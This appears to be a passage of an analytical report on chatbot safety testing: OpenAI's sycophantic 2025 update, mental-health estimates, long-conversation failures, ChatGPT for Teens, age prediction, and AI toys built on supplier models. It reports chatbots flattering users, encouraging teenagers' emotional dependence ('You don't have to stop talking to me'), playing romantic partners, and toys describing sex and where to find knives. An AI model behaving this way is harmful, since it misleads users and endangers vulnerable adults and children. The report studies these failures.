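| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users but also covering suicide and health | HH was among the highest-scoring candidates |
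| Trial with a small share of users | People preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI chose to rely on the trial over the testers. It began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

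That version, from late March, also had the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the version the company had just restored was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

More users wouldn't have kept the user trial from failing, because a trial that measures what people like will favor harmful answers if people like them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes an experiment in which Stanford researchers had more than 1,000 volunteers discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of them modified to be less agreeable. People who got sycophantic answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument, but they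 rated the answers more highly and trusted the chatbot more. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports a similar result from Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, in which people whose judgment the chatbot had undermined initially rated the conversations well.

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT "for deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much even a year before. It said this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The company then added tests for sycophancy and said it would let problems with a model's personality or behavior block a launch.

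This explanation is only partly convincing. The usage study supports OpenAI's view that personal use had grown quickly, and the growth of personal advice made the gap in OpenAI's tests matter more. But the gap existed before then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees were discussing the same risk in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on an OpenAI model and some of its users relied on their companions to cope with depression. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anthropic had also built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

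Sycophancy also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked for guidance on what to do in their own lives in about 6% of claude.ai conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations and therefore about a third of the sycophantic ones. If that 12% share doubled and the other subjects shrank in proportion, the overall rate of sycophancy would rise from 9% to about 11% with no change to the model.

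Anthropic used the finding to train its next models. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7's rate for relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor. Anthropic could aim the training at relationships only because it had first looked at what people were asking.

### Adults in distress

For a long time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how common such signs are (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The last column below converts these estimates into numbers of people, as Platformer did, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

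| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. If the rates stayed the same, 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent on a service with a billion weekly users.

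To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often conversations matched. The company calls the results an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. With events this rare, small errors in detection make a large difference. Suppose that a share t of users really show the signs, that the detector catches a fraction s of them, and that it wrongly flags a fraction f of everybody else. The share it flags is then

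ts + (1 − t)f

If a detector flagged 0.15% of users and caught half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.30% with no false alarms, but about 0.10% if it wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, but the announcement gives no figure for either kind of error. The estimates are good enough to show that the group is large, but not whether it is growing. They also miss users in distress who don't mention it.

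Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range and the 0.07% can both be right, because the range covers people who might be susceptible, while the 0.07% covers people who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

A risk estimate also needs to include how often the model answers these people badly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 as its new default model in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI updated the model on October 3. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August model complied with OpenAI's guidelines in 27% of cases and the October model in 92%. The scores were 77% and 91% for suicide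 and self-harm, and 50% and 97% for emotional reliance.

These results probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, so those models were bound to score badly. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller gain, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers. They also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score above 90% shows that the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, but not that clinicians would approve of 90% of its answers.

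OpenAI estimates that answers that fell short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in real use, but it does not give the rate itself. A fall from 10% to 3% and a fall from 1% to 0.3% are both reductions of 70%, though the first would leave ten times as many people with a bad answer.

### Long conversations

A safety test usually covers a short exchange, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. In August 2025, after parents sued over their teenage son's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

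A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the safeguards never weakened, because it contains more replies. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 1% over ten replies and 26% over 300. Safeguards also weaken as a conversation continues, so 26% would be an underestimate. A developer that tested only short exchanges has assumed that people will use the chatbot that way, and the assumption fails as they come to treat it as a confidant.

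Pressure from users may be one reason for the decline. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 18% of guidance conversations in which the person pushed back against Claude and in 9% of the others. Longer conversations give users more chances to push back and to describe a quarrel only from their own side. But people may push back more in conversations that were difficult from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that pressure caused the sycophancy.

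Developers now test how models behave in long conversations. OpenAI assembled difficult long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory took part in a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model was better at recognizing mental health problems but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made meaningful improvements.

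Risk can be hard to recognize because each message may look harmless by itself. A person might mention losing a job, then giving away a pet, and an hour later ask how many tablets are in a packet. In May 2026, OpenAI called recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". The company has also announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

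### People with nobody else to ask

Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answers score about 5 out of 7 for safety when the user is generic and about 3 when the user is highly vulnerable. A developer that tracks only the average score could therefore overlook a rise in the share of vulnerable users. If highly vulnerable people grew from 5% to 15% of users and everyone else's answers scored 5, the share of people getting "somewhat unsafe" answers would triple, but the average would fall only from 4.9 to 4.7, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

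Having no alternative to AI makes people vulnerable. Claude often recommends a professional when somebody asks about medication or debt, but Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't get or afford one. HealthDay (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 14% said they had been unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% said they hadn't wanted to pay for one.

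Some users can't follow the advice to "see a doctor" because they don't have access to one, and this would be more common if use grew in countries with fewer doctors and therapists. Anthropic plans to create evaluations for high-stakes subjects, with particular attention to people who have no other source of help. These evaluations would probably have to reward answers that help the person judge how urgent the problem is and what they can safely do themselves, instead of answers that refer them to a doctor.

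The lack of an alternative is also the best argument against making a chatbot refuse such questions. Someone who can't see a doctor may be better off with a fairly good answer than with none. A refusal would look safe in a test that counts only bad answers, but the person would still have the problem.

### Do chatbots cause the harm?

In the Pew survey, 30% of US adults said that chatbots make them more productive, and 5% said the opposite. Few reported any effect on their happiness or relationships. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations found that its chatbot's help with personal questions was productive in the vast majority of cases. But people's own reports are unreliable evidence of whether chatbots help them, since users in the Stanford experiment preferred the answers that made them less willing to end a quarrel.

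The evidence of serious harm has a different weakness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that such crises can happen, but not how often they do or whether the same people would have had one anyway. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some will have a crisis while using it even if it has no effect on them.

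It is hard to tell from OpenAI's 0.15% whether the chatbot makes anyone worse, because suicidal thoughts that people already have could produce a figure of that size. Platformer cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness as reporting that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. If each of them mentioned it to a chatbot in just one week of the year, about 0.24% of the age group would do so in an average week. The two rates can't be compared closely, since OpenAI's covers adults of all ages around the world and a narrower set of signs.

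Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Anthropic similarly can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anybody's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

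The Stanford experiment gives evidence of cause and effect because the researchers altered the chatbots themselves, but it measured attitudes after a conversation, not illness or self-harm. Researchers could hardly run the same experiment on suicidal people with a chatbot they expected to respond badly. A California judge is to oversee a group of lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health, so courts may examine whether a chatbot contributed to such harm in individual cases. A verdict about one person wouldn't show how common such harm is.

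A safety assessment can make progress without settling whether chatbots cause mental health crises, which is very hard to test. It is much easier to test whether a chatbot responds well to somebody who is already in crisis, because a clinician can read the conversation and judge the answer. OpenAI knew in April 2025 that some users would ask about suicide, and tested for that. It had no launch test for whether the model would agree too readily with someone who was becoming deluded, though it could have built one without knowing what caused the delusion.

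## What happens when minors use a general-purpose model?

Studies of adult users leave out a large part of ChatGPT's audience. About 100 million people under 18 use it every week, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 safety review by the Youth AI Safety Institute, includes results from the institute's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds. In the survey, 67% had used an AI chatbot, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, far more than any other. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on media and technology.

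### Age in the terms and in the tests

ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13. Those under 18 need a parent's permission, but OpenAI doesn't check for it at sign-up. Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that Anthropic enforces its adults-only rule for Claude by looking for signs of age in users' activity and disabling accounts that seem to belong to minors. Google adds safeguards for registered users under 18, but people can use its chatbot, Gemini, without an account, in which case Google has no stated age to act on. The youngest children in the survey were too young for ChatGPT or Claude under the companies' rules, and some children of that age also talk to such models through AI toys.

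OpenAI's system cards had no dedicated tests for minors until August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, when *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included some "for the first time."

A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within policy in 70.8% of difficult conversations involving gore, down from 83.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI noted that it further restricts gore in ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18. Those restrictions could fail to reach a fourteen-year-old who had registered as 19 or who used another company's app built on the same model.

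### Why results for adults may not carry over

Teenagers ask some questions that adults rarely do, such as how to hide something from a parent. One of the institute's test prompts came from a teenager with a deep cut who couldn't tell her mother and wanted to know how to bandage it. Instructions for dressing the wound might be enough for an adult with a kitchen injury, but this girl may have cut herself on purpose, and the institute thinks a good answer would include asking whether she is safe.

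A correct answer may also be too hard to read. The institute scored replies with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from sentence and word length. Between the summer and September of 2026, ChatGPT's replies to the same mental health prompts rose from grade 8.1 to grade 9.7, even though its messages were about half as long. Some used terms like "phantosmia" (smelling something that isn't there). The formula doesn't measure whether a child understood a reply, but a thirteen-year-old could easily miss that a paragraph of clinical vocabulary means they should go to the emergency room.

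Younger teenagers may also be more likely to do what a chatbot suggests. Earlier Common Sense research, described in KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teens to trust a chatbot's advice. More trust makes a bad answer more likely to do harm, even if the chatbot makes no more mistakes.

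Finally, OpenAI applies stricter limits to teenagers than to adults on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. A strict diet plan might be acceptable for an adult but not for a fifteen-year-old, so a high score under the adult rules is weak evidence of compliance with the teen rules.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra directly against the teen rules, using some of its most challenging examples, derived from real use, in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, gore, sexual content, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the results show how the model treats a teenager the system has already identified, but not how it treats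 one using an adult account.

### From lawsuits to a teen product

In 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself after becoming obsessed with a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters. His mother sued the company in Florida. 404 Media's *ChatGPT will guess your age and might require ID for age verification* mentions a second suit, from September 2025, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to a 13-year-old girl's suicide. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for users under 18 later that year.

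These cases are better evidence about companion apps, which are designed for long, emotional role-play, than about general-purpose models. However, the lawsuit that parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose product.

OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflict. OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 and introduced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18.

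ChatGPT for Teens is a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts, not a separate model or app. One setting, which teenagers can't turn off, reduces sensitive content. Study mode guides students through their homework with hints. Parents who link their account to their child's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. OpenAI also promised that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

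*OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT ahead of adult content* explains that estimating ages was meant both to protect minors and to let OpenAI offer an "adult mode" with erotica. The company's own advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed that plan in January 2026, partly because minors would find ways in, and in March OpenAI postponed it indefinitely. An adult mode would be a clear case of context drift for teenagers on adult accounts, because each mistake by the age software would expose a child to more adult content, even if the software made no more mistakes than before.

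### How age prediction works

OpenAI uses a separate model to estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to a minor. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, and how they use ChatGPT over time. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of their conversations. For example, the model might estimate that an account registered to a 25-year-old belongs to a minor if the user is active mainly after school and asks about eighth-grade algebra.

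When the software moves an account into ChatGPT for Teens, the user gets an email. An adult can reverse the move by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

The software can mistakenly put a minor in the adult product, where the teen limits and parental alerts don't apply, or an adult in the teen product. The Wall Street Journal reported that the software had at times misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in teen mode and worried about giving up privacy to get out.

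Suppose ChatGPT has a billion users, 100 million of them minors, and software has to estimate whether each user is a minor. If it misses 12% of the minors, 12 million of them get the adult product. If it also misjudges 5% of the adults, an invented figure, 45 million adults get the teen product along with 88 million minors. Adults would then be about a third of the teen product's users. The real number of misplaced minors could be much smaller, because many teenagers give their true age, so the software doesn't have to estimate it. But those who lie about their age may be harder to detect.

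OpenAI can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Let p be the estimated probability that a user is a minor, M the cost of treating a minor as an adult, and A the cost of treating an adult as a minor. Putting the user in the teen product has the lower expected cost when

pM > (1 − p)A, or p > A / (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as misplacing an adult, a user should be treated as a minor once the probability that they are one reaches 10%. About a tenth of users in this example are minors, so a new account with no evidence of the user's age would already be at that threshold. OpenAI says it defaults to "a safer experience" when it isn't confident of someone's age or has incomplete information. Taken literally, this would mean starting many new users in the teen product until they showed signs of being adults.

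The loss M also depends on how much safer the teen product is. If its protections don't work, a teenager loses little by being on an adult account.

### The October 2026 assessment

The Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after ChatGPT for Teens launched. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half between August 25 and September 28. Most of the accounts had registered ages from 13 to 17. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer a safe experience.

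The mental health test used 390 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. Testers then recorded what each reply to those prompts contained.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
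| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts and could easily be chance, but both figures are far below the 95% that the institute requires for severe harms. The share of replies naming a hotline changed more, and the change varied widely by topic. It fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed one. Teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

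These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra improved in all six categories for minors. OpenAI measured whether replies stayed within its limits for teenagers, while the institute's referral scores measured whether replies directed a teenager to help. If a model kindly refuses to explain how to purge but doesn't suggest anyone to call, its reply could pass OpenAI's test and fail the institute's. The institute's clinicians thought much of the advice was sound, and found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

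The reason the replies changed is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, during the second round of tests, so the replies could have included fewer hotlines because of the new model or the new teen settings. The institute acknowledges this problem. It didn't calculate how often its testers agreed with one another.

The alerts to parents are the most disputed part of the assessment. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and had testers play teenagers who explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Two other accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's statements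 are.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate" (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation. OpenAI has since added a note about the delay to a help page.

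OpenAI's objection weakens the evidence. Even if six of the accounts had been linked for long enough, six conversations without an alert would be compatible with a system that catches up to 39% of such cases. At 39%, the chance of missing all six is (1 − 0.39)⁶, or about 5%. The institute's explanation about account history is also uncertain. Before the launch, one of the long-running accounts produced two alerts from 541 prompts that warranted a crisis resource. If each such prompt had the same small chance of triggering an alert, short conversations would usually produce none, whatever the account's history.

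Parents can't count on an alert. The two alerts sent before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two sent afterwards came within an hour of testing on those topics, which is an improvement, but didn't give the time of the conversation. An alert can also put a child in danger. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and was afraid of what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him.

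ChatGPT also continued to talk like a friend. The institute ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk to the teenager, but rarely when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. It refused explicit sexual roleplay but sometimes played along as a romantic partner when asked questions like "Are you cheating on me?"

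The homework features were easy to avoid. In 80 runs where students weren't in Study mode, ChatGPT suggested the mode in 91% of them but completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode, but a teenager can leave the mode by deleting "@study" from the message box.

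Teenagers who register as adults may never get the teen product. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and mentioned middle school, puberty and locker combinations. In some prompts, they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts into ChatGPT for Teens. Seven days may be too short for software that relies partly on patterns of use over time, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a policy of choosing the safer experience when in doubt.

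An "unacceptable" rating reflects the institute's standards as well as its measurements. The institute doesn't average its scores, and falling short on one severe harm is enough for the lowest child safety rating. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, but this conclusion went against the funder. Other general-purpose chatbots have similar weaknesses. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions in teenagers, although they had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide.

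### Laws and bills

By August 2026, US state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, and Congress had several more, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). One federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companion chatbots, require age verification, and make it a crime for companies to knowingly provide children with chatbots that can produce sexual content (*OpenAI's adult mode hits second delay over child safety concerns*, 2026). Another, the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off push notifications.

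Companion chatbots are hard to define in a bill because a teenager can use a general-purpose chatbot as a companion. A definition based on how the company markets the product could miss much of this use, while one based on what the product can do could also cover homework help.

Some rules affect chatbots indirectly. A new California law will require companies to turn off personalized advertising for teenagers, who won't be able to turn it back on on their own. Since April 2026, app stores in Singapore have had to stop users under 18 from downloading inappropriate apps, such as dating services. The stores can check age with an identity document, credit card information, a face scan or patterns of use. Singapore's government plans to extend age checks to social media and is studying safeguards for AI chatbots.

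### Should companies have to check every user's age?

Koh argues that companies should check users' ages, because safeguards for teenagers can't protect those who give a false age or use a chatbot without an account. The institute's experience with the accounts of supposed 19-year-olds supports this. Koh also warns that if only some companies check, young users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions. A requirement that covered every company would reduce this problem, although it would be hard to enforce against foreign services or models that people run on their own computers.

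Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes age checks for all users because they would inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information. Ambrose also thinks lawmakers are copying social media measures that cut children off from a technology's benefits instead of addressing its particular risks. Under Ambrose's alternative, a parent could mark a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for this "child flag" and block that content on those devices, and nobody would need to upload an ID.

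The privacy objection is serious, but using software to estimate age also intrudes on privacy. OpenAI's age prediction examines when people use ChatGPT and what they talk about, even if they never send a selfie. A child flag would reveal less, but it would protect only children whose parents turn it on, and a child could still borrow an unmarked device. The Youth AI Safety Institute points out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

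The objection about access applies more to bans than to age checks. A company that identifies a teenager through an age check can offer them a different product, as OpenAI does, or close the account, as Anthropic does. Closing accounts reduces the number of minors on Claude, but undetected minors still use a product that Anthropic assessed for adults.

Age checks can also fail when someone other than the verified adult uses the account. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has proved they are an adult, so the software would not look for signs of a child if a twelve-year-old later used a parent's verified account on the family tablet.

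The communication researcher Zhang Renwen told Koh that youth safety filters should be the default for everyone. The institute similarly recommends that OpenAI treat all users as minors unless it has verified that they are adults. A teenager who lied about their age would still get the teen protections, and only adults who wanted to remove them would have to show ID. But many adults would either live with limits meant for children or give up some privacy to avoid them. This default also wouldn't improve the protections themselves. Most of the failures in the October assessment happened on accounts whose owners had registered as teenagers, so a more accurate age check would not have prevented them.

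## What happens when a model is built into another company's product?

OpenAI's age prediction and parental alerts work on ChatGPT accounts, so they don't cover a four-year-old who talks to a teddy bear without one, even if an OpenAI model writes the bear's answers. The company that makes the bear is a downstream developer, meaning it builds its product on another company's model. This kind of integration leaves the model's weights unchanged but replaces much of the surrounding system that the supplier tested.

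### From the supplier to the child

When a child asks an AI toy a question, the toy records it and software turns it into text. The toy company adds a system prompt, which usually gives the model a persona (a name and a character to play), and sends everything to the model's supplier through the API. The answer comes back as text, and the toy reads it aloud. The table shows this route for an OpenAI model.

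| | In ChatGPT | Through the API | In an AI toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | OpenAI's | None until a customer writes one | The toy company's |
| Persona | An assistant | None in particular | A friend, such as a bear or a rocket |
| Filters | OpenAI's | OpenAI's monitoring, plus optional tools for customers | Whatever the toy company adds |
| Audience | People aged 13 and over | Programmers and companies | Children, some as young as 3 |
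| Age checks | A stated age and age prediction | None for the product's users | Sometimes an age that a parent enters |
| Sight of conversations | OpenAI has the text and the account's history | OpenAI gets the text, but usually not the speaker's age | The toy company may have recordings and the age setting |

Each company has only part of the information about the model and its users. OpenAI knows how it tested the model, but thousands of children may look to it like traffic from one business customer. The toy company can't inspect the model, though it knows that its customers are small children.

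Parts of the toy other than the model can also cause failures. Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. Typing test questions into the underlying model would not have revealed this problem. Integration can also make a model safer. Miko 3 seemed to forget each question as soon as it had answered, so nobody could lead it gradually from an innocent subject to an unsuitable one.

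### What the toys told testers

These observations come from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes a toy safety report before Christmas each year. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's first tests of toys with built-in chatbots. The group bought Miko 3, FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear, a stuffed rocket from Curio called Grok (unrelated to xAI's model), and a robot that couldn't stay connected to the internet. Testers asked the three working toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

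In short exchanges, the toys usually avoided questions about sex and drugs or told the child to ask an adult. Their answers about dangerous objects varied more. Grok told the child where to look only for plastic bags, and Miko 3 did so for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave likely places for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, though it often advised asking an adult in the same reply.

The toys differed more in longer conversations. Grok kept to its limits. Kumma, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, explained sexual positions and how to tie up a partner, and it raised sexual role-play scenarios that the testers hadn't mentioned. GPT-4o was Kumma's default model, but owners could choose another on a web page. Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, so those instructions are not evidence about OpenAI's model.

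Murray and colleagues couldn't determine which model the other two toys used. Curio, which makes Grok, lists OpenAI and Perplexity in its privacy policy among the companies that may receive a child's data, but doesn't name a model. Miko 3's packaging and product page don't mention one either. Kumma may therefore have done worse than Grok because of its model, its prompt or its filters.

Much of what Kumma, a stuffed bear that uses GPT-4o, said would be unremarkable in a conversation with an adult. Someone who has just moved into a rented house might ask where people usually keep the knives, and an adult might want to know how couples practice bondage safely. A supplier that tested GPT-4o's answers for adults could reasonably have approved them, but they became dangerous when a toy gave them to a user who might be four years old.

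The tests don't show how often this happens. The testers brought up "kink" themselves, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to use the word or to ask such persistent questions. Common Sense Media (2026) found 27% of AI toys' outputs in its tests inappropriate for children, although every toy had guardrails. But that rate is based on testers' questions, and children in ordinary play may ask very different ones.

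### How suppliers and shops responded

OpenAI told the group that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. It also said that its usage policies require companies building on the models to "keep minors safe", and that it monitors its services for violations. These positions are hard to reconcile in a toy for children aged 3 to 12. The toy breaks the age rule by design if the rule covers the child who speaks to it. If the rule covers only the company with the API account, it doesn't protect the child.

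A day after the PIRG report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying this was "for violating our policies." FoloToy stopped selling the bear. By December it was on sale again and no longer taught children to light matches or discussed kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The improvement could have come from a new prompt, better filters or a different model.

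OpenAI acted quickly once a consumer group had done the testing, but suppliers did little to find out in advance what their customers were making. In March 2026, PIRG reported that it had signed up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. A question at sign-up won't stop a developer who lies, but without one the supplier can't know when an honest customer plans to use its model in a product for young children.

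PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two others, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters weakened as conversations continued. The panda also gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. PIRG had found that the bunny gave explicit answers the year before, and the toy's maker had promised a detailed review.

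More than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found over 50 on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages 3 and up could connect to ChatGPT.

By November 21, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys that PIRG flagged (Belsky, 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). By December 2, Amazon was removing most chatbot toys for children, but eBay had not followed (Tangermann, 2026, *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*). Brands now need Amazon's approval to sell AI toys on its site. Some toys have slipped through, and AI companions for adults remain on sale (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*).

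Retailers can refuse to stock a toy, but its maker can still sell it directly, as FoloToy did with Kumma through its own website in 2025. Governments could restrict such sales. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission in March to use its full authority against toy sellers that mislead parents or treat them unfairly. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that a California law will soon ban the sale of AI chatbot toys for four years.

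### A car dealer's chatbot

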